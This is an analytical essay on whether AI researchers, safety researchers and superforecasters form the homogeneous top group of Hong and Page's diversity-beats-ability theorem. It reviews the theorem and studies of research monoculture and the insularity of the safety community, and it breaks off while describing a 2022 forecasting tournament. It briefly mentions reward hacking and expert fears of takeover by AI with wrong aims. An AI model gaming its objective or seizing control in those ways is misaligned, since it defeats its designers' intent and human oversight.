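# Whether AI Risk Experts Are the Homogeneous Top Group of the Diversity-Beats-Ability Theorem

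## What the theorem says about the best performers

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved the diversity-beats-ability theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). It states that, under stated conditions, a randomly drawn group of problem solvers working together does better than a group of the individually best ones. Their explanation is that the top performers on the same test tend to search for answers in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places, and a team of them gets little further than one of them alone. A random team has weaker members, but they get stuck in different places and can help one another out.

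Political theorists have used the theorem to argue for democracy and against rule by experts. Governments, companies and journalists also rely on experts when they ask AI researchers, AI safety researchers and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of highly accurate forecasts in tournaments with scored questions) how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The theorem gives a formal reason to expect a more mixed panel to do better only if these experts resemble its top performers. One view is that they do, because they think alike. One reply is that they disagree too sharply to count as a homogeneous group. Another is that most of them were never ranked by ability, so they are not a top group at all. Judging between these views requires knowing what the theorem assumes and implies about the best performers.

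### Searching until stuck

Hong and Page start with a hiring problem in which an organisation tests 1,000 applicants. Their scores run from 60 to 90 per cent, so all of them are capable. Should the organisation hire the 20 top scorers, or 20 applicants at random? Earlier research had shown that a group usually beats its best single member, but it was little help in choosing between these two groups.

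Hong and Page describe a problem as a set of possible solutions, X, and a function, V, that gives each solution a value. The solutions might be designs for a petrol engine and the values their fuel efficiency. Each problem solver, or agent, has a way of representing the solutions, which they call a perspective, and a rule for which solutions to try next, which they call a heuristic. An agent eventually reaches a solution that her heuristic cannot improve on. That solution is a local optimum for her, even if there is a much better one she never tries.

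Their computer simulation simplifies this to a circle of 2,000 points. Each point is a solution with a random value between 0 and 100, independent of its neighbours' values. All agents see the same circle, so they share one perspective and differ only in their heuristics. A heuristic is an ordered list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

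Hong and Page illustrate the search on a smaller circle of 200 points. An agent with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194. She first looks one step ahead, at 195. If 195 is no better, she stays put and looks four steps ahead, at 198. If 198 is better, she moves there and looks eleven steps ahead, which takes her past the end of the circle to point 9. If 9 is better still, she moves there and returns to the start of her list, looking one step ahead at point 10. She stops when none of her three steps leads to a better point.

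Nothing in this search is left to chance once the starting point is fixed. If φ(x) stands for the point where an agent ends up after starting at x, her score is the expected value of that end point:

E(V; φ, ν) = Σ V(φ(x)) · ν(x), summed over all x in X

Here ν(x) is the probability that the search begins at x. In the simulation every starting point is equally likely, so an agent's score is the average of the values at the 2,000 end points. In the theorem, calling an agent "best" means only that it ranks high on this score.

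Groups search in turns. The first agent searches until she is stuck, the second continues from that point, and so on. After the last agent gets stuck, the first tries again, and the search ends only at a point where every member is stuck. Hong and Page point out that this holds for any procedure in which the group keeps going while one member sees something better, although the procedure affects which of the shared sticking points the group reaches. A newcomer therefore helps a team by being able to leave points where all the others are stuck, and her own score is a poor guide to whether she can.

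On the circle, whether an agent is stuck at a point depends on which three step lengths she has, not on their order. A group is stuck when none of its members' step lengths leads to a higher point. So the group's ability to avoid getting stuck depends on how many of the twelve step lengths its members have between them.

### What the top group looks like

In one run that Hong and Page describe as representative, only three points separated the best of the 1,320 agents (87.3) from the worst (84.3). The ten best agents averaged 87.1 on their own, and ten agents picked at random averaged 85.6. Working in turns, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. Teamwork added about six points to the top group's score and about nine to the random group's, so the random group went from 1.5 points behind to 1.5 points ahead.

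The averages over 50 trials show the same pattern:

| Group size and longest step | Score, best agents | Score, random agents | Diversity, best agents | Diversity, random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Diversity here is the average share of places in which two members' lists have different numbers. Two heuristics picked at random differ in about 92 per cent of places on average, so the random groups are about as varied as chance would make them, and the top groups are clearly less varied.

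The row for groups of twenty matters for any application to real people. Doubling the group size while keeping the same 1,320 agents cut the random group's lead from about two points to less than one. A larger top group includes lower-ranked agents, which are less like the leaders. Enlarging the pool to 6,840 agents, by allowing steps of up to 20, raised the lead to more than two and a half points. The top group is most uniform when it is a small fraction of a very large pool.

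The simulation holds up. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran it with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes, as they call the circles with their values. The best nine averaged 92.53 and the random nine 94.82, and the random group came out ahead in 97.6 per cent of the runs. They also printed the heuristics of the top nine agents on ten landscapes, which shows the likeness better than any percentage. On the first landscape the nine best, sorted by the step lengths they use, were:

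| Step lengths | Number of agents | Their heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 12 | four | (4, 5, 12), (5, 12, 4), (12, 4, 5), (12, 5, 4) |
| 2, 4 and 12 | three | (4, 12, 2), (12, 2, 4), (12, 4, 2) |
| 4, 6 and 12 | two | (6, 12, 4), (12, 4, 6) |

All nine top performers contain the step lengths 4 and 12. If order is ignored, there are only three different agents, one for each row. Together, the nine use five of the twelve step lengths, compared with an average of about eleven for nine agents picked at random.

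The list also shows that Hong and Page's percentages understate how similar the agents are. Their measure compares heuristics position by position, so (12, 4, 5) and (4, 5, 12) count as completely different, although the two agents get stuck at the same points. By that measure, the nine agents above are still about 77 per cent diverse.

The leaders share numbers because steps of 4 and 12 happened to lead to good points more often than other steps on this circle, and ranking agents by a single score puts those with these steps at the top. On the next two landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, no top agent has a 4 or a 12, which is one of their reasons for doubting that a high scorer in this model should be called an expert.

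### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers more than the cases somebody has simulated, but it needs several assumptions. Hong and Page take a finite set of solutions with a single best one, whose value is 1. An agent's search always ends at a solution at least as good as the one where it started, and an agent who has stopped does not start moving again on her own. Hong and Page then add three conditions.

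- Difficulty: no agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution short of the best, the population contains at least one agent who can improve on it.
- Uniqueness: exactly one kind of agent has the highest score.

The theorem also requires different solutions to have different values. Hong and Page did not state this condition, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson later supplied it.

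Suppose we repeatedly draw agents at random from this population, so that the same kind of agent can appear many times. According to the theorem, with probability one there are numbers N and N₁, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ agents drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best agents from a separate draw of N.

The proof combines two ideas, one about each group. For the random group, the diversity condition ensures that some kind of agent can improve on any solution short of the best. That kind has some positive probability m of turning up in each draw, so the chance that n agents in a row are all stuck at that solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With three equally common kinds of agent, for instance, the chance that ten draws all miss the one kind that can improve on the solution is below 2 per cent. Since there are only finitely many solutions,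 a random group that keeps growing eventually finds the best one from every starting point.

If the draw is large enough, the top group has no diversity. Call the best kind of agent φ*. If φ* makes up one agent in a thousand in the population, then by the law of large numbers it will make up about one in a thousand of any large draw. A large enough draw therefore contains more than N₁ copies of φ*, and since no agent scores higher, the N₁ best agents are all copies of φ*. They all get stuck in the same places, so together they score what one of them scores alone, which is less than 1 by the difficulty condition. Hong and Page choose N₁ large enough for the random group to pass that score, and then a draw size N large enough to fill the top group with copies. They set N at no less than twice N₁ divided by the frequency of φ*. If φ* were one agent in 1,320, a top group of ten would require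 a draw of at least 26,400.

The likeness of the best performers follows from a pool that is very large compared with the group, a single score that ranks everyone in it, and there being one best kind of agent on that score. None of the theorem's assumptions states that the best performers are alike, and the diversity condition, which concerns the whole population, if anything favours difference. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) disputes this description, arguing that the likeness is "established by assumption" because the rules of the draw let the same agent appear any number of times. The result does depend on those rules, and the step from them to a group of copies is short. But the likeness is still a conclusion rather than an assumption, and the difference matters when the agents are people, because calling them the top experts does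 not make them alike. Anyone who wants to use the theorem to show that they are alike has to show that somebody ranked a large pool on one score and took the group from the very top.

Hong and Page regard the copies as an artefact of the simple, finite version of the theorem. In a more general version, they write, the best agents are similar but not necessarily identical. The simulation is closer to this general version because each of its 1,320 agents is unique. Its top group is only less diverse than a random one, and this weaker similarity is the only kind one could hope to find among people.

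### An example with four solutions

Readers can check all of this by hand in a small example from Romaniega. It has four solutions and three agents, and the table shows where each agent ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Agent 1 ends at | Agent 2 ends at | Agent 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

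If every start is equally likely, agent 1 scores (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Agents 2 and 3 each score 0.6875. Agent 1 is the unique best agent, no agent always reaches d, and from each of a, b and c, at least one agent can move on, so the example meets the theorem's conditions.

Two copies of agent 1 score 0.75, the same as one, because both stop at b when they start from a or b. The two weaker agents, 2 and 3, do better together. Starting at a, agent 3 moves to b, then agent 2 moves to c, where both are stuck. Starting at b, they also reach c. Their score is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1) / 4 = 0.8125. (Romaniega remarks of this example that a group without agent 1 cannot outperform agent 1, but his own table contradicts this.) Agents 1 and 2 together reach d from every starting point and score 1.

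Agents 1 and 3, the remaining pair, behave differently but together score 0.75, the same as agent 1 alone, because both get stuck at b. A difference between problem solvers helps a group only if it appears at points where the group would otherwise stop.

Suppose we draw two agents at random, with all three kinds equally common and repeats allowed. The average score over the nine possible draws is about 0.81. In a large enough pool, the top two agents would both be copies of agent 1, which together score 0.75, so this is a small example of the theorem's result that a random group can outperform a group of the best agents.

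If copies are forbidden, the guarantee no longer holds. The top pair must then be agent 1 and either agent 2 or agent 3, who are tied for second. With agent 2, the top pair scores 1 and nothing can beat it. With agent 3, it scores 0.75 and both of the other pairs beat it. The result depends on whether the second-best agent gets stuck in the same places as the best. With groups of three there is nothing to compare, because there are only three agents and both groups contain all of them. Romaniega concludes more generally that the theorem need not hold when nobody can appear twice, because the best group may already contain everyone who makes the random group good.

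No real panel contains copies of one person, so the theorem's proof is less useful for understanding real experts than the nine heuristics from the first landscape, which belong to nine separate but nearly interchangeable agents. Calling a panel of experts a top group in the relevant sense means claiming that its members are roughly as interchangeable as those nine agents.

### From high scorers to experts

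Hong and Page's theorem concerns only functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They distinguish this from identity diversity, which covers differences in demographic characteristics, cultural background, training and expertise. They think it plausible that identity shapes how people approach problems, but they do not prove it, and they warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. A panel can therefore be functionally uniform even if it includes men and women from many countries, or functionally diverse even if its members have similar backgrounds.

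Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has done much to bring the theorem into democratic theory, distinguishes cognitive diversity from its causes, such as gender or ethnicity, and from its symptoms, such as differences of viewpoint and opinion (*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, 2012). This distinction makes it harder to tell from experts' answers alone whether they think alike, since people who reason in the same way can disagree because they started from different facts, and people who reason differently can still agree.

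Her argument for democracy is that a group's cognitive diversity often matters more for solving problems than its members' ability, and that including more people is the easiest way to increase that diversity. More inclusive groups will therefore tend to be smarter, even if their average member is somewhat less able, provided that average ability stays above some threshold and other things are equal. She calls this generalisation "Numbers Trumps Ability" and uses it to argue for choosing representatives by lot instead of by election.

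Landemore takes four conditions from Page's later presentation of the theorem and finds each fairly reasonable: the problem must be hard, the participants must be reasonably smart, they must get stuck in different places, and both the pool and the group must be large enough. She also states an assumption left implicit in the circle of 2,000 points, that the group can evaluate any proposed solution accurately and with little effort, which she compares to having an "oracle". Nobody has an oracle for whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a panel that hears two rival estimates cannot look up which is better and adopt it.

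Landemore's main real-life example is a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where people were being mugged on a dark bridge. The police proposed posting a car nearby, which worked only while the car was there, and then considered an undercover officer. At a later meeting, somebody suggested lights. A city technician objected that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting complicated, so somebody else suggested solar lamps. An accountant said the city could not afford them, and another participant proposed asking for federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps, and according to Landemore, residents had reported no more muggings there by November 2010.

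She presents the case as one where a group of non-experts did better than the experts, the police. It illustrates well how people can get one another unstuck. It is weaker as evidence against experts, because the technician and the accountant were also specialists, and without them the group would not have known which ideas were feasible. The case shows a single profession failing when it searched among the solutions it knew best. Landemore admits that the example is somewhat idealised and that her argument as a whole is "purely a priori", so applying it to actual democracies would require further work on whether the assumptions hold.

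Landemore is bolder elsewhere, arguing in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that the whole group judges most political questions more reliably than any subset of experts picked in advance. In her book *Democratic Reason*, she writes that a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator", as quoted in a critical reply, *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016). The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had drawn a similar conclusion in 2006. Grim and colleagues quote her as holding that Hong and Page showed that diverse collections of non-experts solve many problems better than experts do, and that democracy is therefore better than technocracy at finding answers. They add that Hong and Page themselves tend to avoid the word "experts".

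Applying the theorem's claim about high scorers to experts requires a reason to think that experts are alike. Landemore gives one in passing, that people with the same schooling and trade tend to think more alike. This may well be true, but it is not the theorem's reason. The model does not include schooling, and its best agents resemble one another only because a single score selected them from a large pool. If experts think alike because they trained together, and not because anyone ranked them, the worry about shared blind spots still stands, but the theorem's explanation for it does not apply.

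Landemore herself also uses ancient Athens to illustrate a limit to the argument. When the assembly discussed building a ship, it listened only to shipbuilders and similar experts, but anybody could speak about the general direction of the city. She takes this to mean that on some questions nobody can identify the experts beforehand. In AI risk, whether a given training method leaves a system with dangerous aims is closer to the shipbuilding question, while how governments and companies will behave under competition is closer to the question of the city's direction. An argument for including everyone is more convincing for the second question.

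"AI risk expert" is used loosely here for three groups. AI researchers work on artificial intelligence in general, and most do not specialise in its dangers. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Superforecasters are included if they have made forecasts about AI risk. They qualify because of their record on other questions with known outcomes, whether or not they know much about machine learning.

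The groups overlap. A safety researcher who does technical work on machine learning is also an AI researcher, so a broad survey of the field and a survey of safety specialists can include the same people. An AI researcher can also be a superforecaster, though neither qualification implies the other. Agreement between two of the groups may therefore come partly from the same people answering twice, and two groups may differ sharply even if each is largely uniform.

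## The case that AI risk experts think alike

AI risk experts could share blind spots even if nobody selected them by score. They may have learned the same methods, and they may read the same forums, write papers together and depend on the same funders. Some may have entered the field because they were already worried about AI.

These causes would produce different patterns of similarity. Common training would make researchers alike even if they had never met. Contact would make colleagues more alike than strangers, and more so over time. Self-selection would make newcomers alike on the day they arrived. None of these causes applies well to superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in tournaments, so the case is mostly about AI researchers and AI safety researchers.

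### One way of building AI

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers used several quite different methods to get computers to learn from data, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and very large numbers of parameters, has since displaced the others. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how this happened, using interviews with researchers, officials and executives, archival research, and estimates of how much AI researchers published on each technique between 1993 and 2018.

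Their story starts with a funding crisis. By the 1980s rival camps in AI had argued for decades without settling much, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted to see what it was getting for its money. It began to run competitions, now called benchmarks, in which every team worked on the same task and the most accurate program on a set of unseen examples won. In the first, in 1987, a statistical speech recogniser narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively, and the accuracy scores settled an argument that had gone on for years.

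For the next two decades accuracy mattered most, but reviewers and theorists also cared whether a method was simple, explainable or able to learn from few examples. The rival methods were all reasonably accurate, so several survived. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 per cent lower than any competitor's. From 2013 publications on neural networks rose sharply. Publications on the other methods stayed roughly level while the field as a whole grew exponentially, so their share shrank.

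Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture". They blame it partly on career incentives. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the top score, the safe course is to improve the current winner slightly. Large technology companies strengthened the habit because they had the data and computing power to keep scaling up the winning method. An executive at a Microsoft subsidiary told them that "everyone's using the same technology from a modeling perspective". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that deep learning is so opaque that researchers struggle to judge it except by its scores, which further entrenches the benchmarks.

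This part of the case comes closest to the theorem's mechanism, because a single score decides which methods survive. But the agents in Hong and Page's model keep their heuristics whatever they score, whereas AI researchers could switch to the winning method, and many did. Imitation makes researchers alike across the whole field, not only at the top. A random draw of AI researchers would then add little that the leading ones lack, so the variety the theorem requires would have to come from outside the field.

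A larger but less direct study gives a milder picture. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, picked out the AI papers from the 1.84 million papers on a large preprint server up to August 2020. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the abstracts into 750 topics, and dropped 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret. They measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

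On measures that account for how papers were spread across topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. It also levelled off, and sometimes fell, when Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic model and equal numbers of papers from each year. They read this as broadly consistent with a narrowing. That reading is generous, because their own curve shows that AI research was more varied in 2020 than in 2012. Their result is still compatible with Koch and Peterson's, because the two studies count different things. Researchers were using fewer methods and applying one of them to a growing range of subjects.

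In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with at least one author employed by a company covered a less diverse set of topics than other papers on every measure. The evidence for this gap was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of that analysis, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, although these estimates had wide margins of error. A government that assembles a panel of eminent AI researchers will probably recruit from places like these, so its panel may be narrower than the field.

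When judging the risk of catastrophe, someone who has only worked with one kind of system will probably draw on it to imagine what AI can do and how it might fail. If all her colleagues have the same background, a danger from a different design could surprise all of them. The rise of deep learning is a loose precedent. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers did not anticipate it because they thought deep networks were impractical to run and lacked theoretical elegance.

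But the precedent gives a reason to doubt the argument. The researchers who missed deep learning were working with half a dozen competing methods, yet they made the same mistake about where their field was going. Researchers can evidently use different methods and still make the same forecast, so those who share one technique could also hold many views about the future. Koch and Peterson's interviews support this. The deep learning researcher François Chollet told them that making models bigger had been yielding diminishing returns for years and that the field would eventually have to explore new directions. Koch and Peterson think the same approach may be bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI. People can agree completely on how to build AI today and still disagree about where it leads, which is what they have to judge when asked about catastrophe.

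### The small world of AI safety

The evidence about safety researchers concerns their community more than their technique. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds web forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. The discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing the risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds large language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

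The paper argues that thousands of steps like hers have produced a single "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It traces this community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of risks to humanity's existence. Four kinds of activity hold the community together: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker set up with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, also helped by paying for many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022. The fund collapsed along with his exchange, but the community carried on.

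The phrase "methods of producing knowledge" matters most to the claim that safety researchers share heuristics. Shared methods might support that claim if newcomers learn from the same forums which arguments to take seriously and which questions to ask next, but shared values would not be enough, since people who all want to prevent a catastrophe can look for it in different places. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related complaint that by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, these researchers left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength would be regular criticism from people with other training.

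Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe what the shared methods might be. They say that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky first framed advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and that an influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers in this tradition tend to trace failures to a badly specified objective, while researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, tend to trace them to the society and institutions that produced the system.

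In Hong and Page's terms, this is a difference in perspective, because the two camps represent the same failure differently. It is the best reason in this literature to think that safety researchers share something that matters for solving problems. But the evidence comes from reading the field's main texts, not from observing researchers at work. Even a shared perspective would not settle the question, because the agents in Hong and Page's simulation also share one and the random teams still do well.

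Roytburg and Miller's main contribution is a count of co-authorships. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties stayed within a camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

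The headline figure of 83.1 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because it appears to leave out ties to mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network. A rate of 73.5 per cent means about 2.77 ties between safety researchers for every tie across the divide, and 68.2 per cent means about 2.14 ties between ethics researchers. Together that makes 4.92 ties within the camps for each one across, which gives 83.1 per cent without counting any ties to mixed authors. The clustering among the more specialised authors is still real, since 1,233 are pure safety authors and 1,003 are pure ethics authors, and random pairing would keep only about half their ties within a camp.

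Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but this too is weaker evidence than it appears that the two sides depend on a few go-betweens. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the share was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with a great many others, and it would appear however one divided the authors.

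A panel drawn only from safety researchers would leave out ethics researchers, who take a different approach. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analyzes 3,555 papers, finds that the two fields share several research problems but approach them differently. Ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and on harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate the risks of new capabilities. If two people work on the same problem from different starting points, one may well be able to help when the other gets stuck. However, even a complete separation between the fields would not show that safety researchers resemble one another.

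### What safety researchers say about themselves

In early 2024 AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most respondents were under 30 and that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 55 per cent called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. On standard personality questions, respondents scored above the general population in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). They put little weight on tradition and authority.

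Most of these facts, such as the respondents' age and sex, concern identity, and the personality scores are averages. A group can be more open than the public on average while its members still vary a great deal. For example, when AE Studio measured how much respondents valued individual liberty, the answers roughly followed a bell curve. High openness is also weak evidence that people think alike, because openness is a willingness to engage with new ideas.

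Traits may still influence opinions. Personality and moral scores predicted respondents' positions on alignment questions better than chance, and how much a person valued liberty was the best single predictor of support for pausing or drastically slowing AI development. Women were somewhat more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary and somewhat less likely to see alignment as a matter of control, but the survey included only about a dozen women, so this difference is only suggestive.

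Respondents to the survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside it. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work. Yet they generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspects that people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, and calls these approaches "something of a local optimum in the current research landscape".

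That is nearly the theorem's diagnosis in its own terms, and the suspected cause resembles the career incentives that Koch and Peterson found in AI research as a whole. The respondents could see the problem, but this matters little, since people can know they are stuck without having a way out. But AE Studio openly says it wants to pursue neglected approaches, so it had a reason to find that the popular ones were not enough. Its finding that researchers see their community as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers is weaker still, because it comes from a language model's summary of optional written answers.

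AE Studio also recruited nearly all of its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where this community gathers, and promised to donate 40 dollars for each eligible response. One respondent, Williams, reported hearing about the survey in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time, and doubted whether he counted as an alignment researcher. The programme became the most popular choice for the donations, with 37 respondents naming it. The survey therefore mostly reached people connected to this community, and safety researchers who never visit these forums may be rather different.

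### Worried before they arrived

Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to spend a career preventing it from causing a catastrophe. Most people who do so presumably took the danger seriously beforehand, so part of their agreement about it predates their work in the field. The opposite selection may occur among AI researchers, since anyone who expects AI to do terrible harm has a reason not to build it. People within each field could then think alike even if they had learned little from their work.

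Self-selection is a good argument against judging AI risk by how many experts believe in it. If 90 per cent of safety researchers believe that AI is dangerous, the figure partly reflects who applied to work in the field. Self-selection is a weaker argument that they share heuristics, because it filters people by their conclusions, which they may have reached in different ways.

A field that people join out of concern becomes uniform in its reasoning only if that concern tends to come from one kind of reasoning. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments about AI risk. Half judge them by extending trends in what AI can do, and half by looking at how governments and companies handled earlier dangerous technologies. If one student in ten from each half becomes worried and joins the field, it gains 50 people of each kind, who share a conclusion but whose ways of reasoning are as mixed as before.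 If instead one in five of those who extend trends joins, but only one in fifty of those who look at history, the field gains 100 people of the first kind and 10 of the second, so 91 per cent of the newcomers reason in the same way.

Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. AE Studio found raised neuroticism among people in alignment and in effective altruism, and suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws them there. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*, a discussion of a different survey by one of its researchers, reports that the effective altruists surveyed tended towards lower neuroticism. It adds that the survey could not show whether calmer people were more likely to join or more anxious people were more likely to leave, and that finding out would mean measuring the same people over several years.

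The same difficulty arises in separating self-selection from training and contact. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student who goes through all three in a few years. She learns the standard methods in her degree, joins the campus group because she is worried, and then finds colleagues and reading on the forums. If she ends up thinking like everyone else in the field, we can't tell from a survey taken at the end which of these was responsible. The cause matters in practice because it affects whom a panel should add. A panel could correct for common training by adding people from other disciplines, but to correct for self-selection it would need people who know the subject well and were never especially worried about it.

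### Shared background and shared heuristics

The best reply to this evidence is that two people can know the same people and have read the same books but still reason differently. In Hong and Page's model, problem solvers are alike when they get stuck at the same points, and the studies mostly did not measure that.

| Study | What it drew on | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and Peterson | Publication rates from 1993 to 2018, interviews, archives | Which techniques AI researchers use, and why |
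| Klinger and colleagues | Preprints up to August 2020 | What AI papers are about |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 | Who writes papers with whom |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | 3,555 papers | Which problems each field works on, and its general approach |
| *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* | Forums, forecasting, research and prizes | How a community forms and spreads its ideas |
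| AE Studio | About 125 survey responses | Traits, politics and opinions |

Only Roytburg and Miller's study is entirely about ties, and they say it measures social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. Koch and Peterson come closer to heuristics, since a technique is a rule for what to try next, but the techniques they study are for building AI systems, not for judging whether those systems will cause a catastrophe. The work on the epistemic culture of AI safety does cover ways of reasoning about risk, but it describes the community as a whole, and many of its members could reason differently.

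Researchers could test directly whether experts think alike by giving them the same unfamiliar scenario, having them work through it separately, and recording which considerations each one raises and where each one stops. If most of them stopped in the same place, and outsiders with enough technical knowledge did not, that would be real evidence that the experts think alike.

Until somebody does this, a defender of the claim can fairly say that background is some evidence. People who learn from the same texts probably pick up some of the same habits, and it would be surprising if years of shared forums, funders and colleagues had no effect. But to match the theorem's top group, experts would need to share more than some habits. Grim and colleagues listed the nine best agents on one landscape, and all nine shared two of their three step lengths, which is much more similarity than a shared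 reading list can establish.

Interviews show how experts reason more directly than citation counts or personality scales do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims. But the interviewer heard more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. The sample is small, and different conclusions do not prove that the experts reason differently, but people who thought almost identically would probably disagree less.

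Insiders can also misread the field. Most of the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey did not expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also thought the community saw safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most of its members did not. The field's reputation for thinking alike may come partly from beliefs that its members wrongly attribute to one another.

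## The case that AI risk experts disagree too sharply

Some AI risk experts think AI is almost certain to wipe out humanity this century, and others put the chance below one in a million. If they were as interchangeable as the nine best agents on Grim and colleagues' first landscape, they ought to give similar answers after seeing the same evidence. There is little reason to worry that they share blind spots, since another expert is probably insisting on whatever one of them overlooks.

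People who reason alike may still disagree because they know different facts, so disagreement is much stronger evidence that experts reason differently if it persists after they have shared what they know. If experts spent months reading one another's arguments, with money on offer for changing minds, and still ended up far apart, missing information would be a poor explanation. The most likely remaining explanation would be that they weigh the same information differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran something close to this experiment in 2022.

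### A tournament designed to change minds

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. That works badly for existential risk, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly, in some cases not until 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, therefore rewarded good arguments as well as good forecasts.

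*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on threats to humanity. The organisers wanted superforecasters and specialists in AI, biological risks, climate change and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

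A total of 169 people took part. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. People who compare "the experts" with "the superforecasters" on AI are usually quoting the median of those 30.

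The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts to discuss and revise them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The last stage ended on 31 October. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

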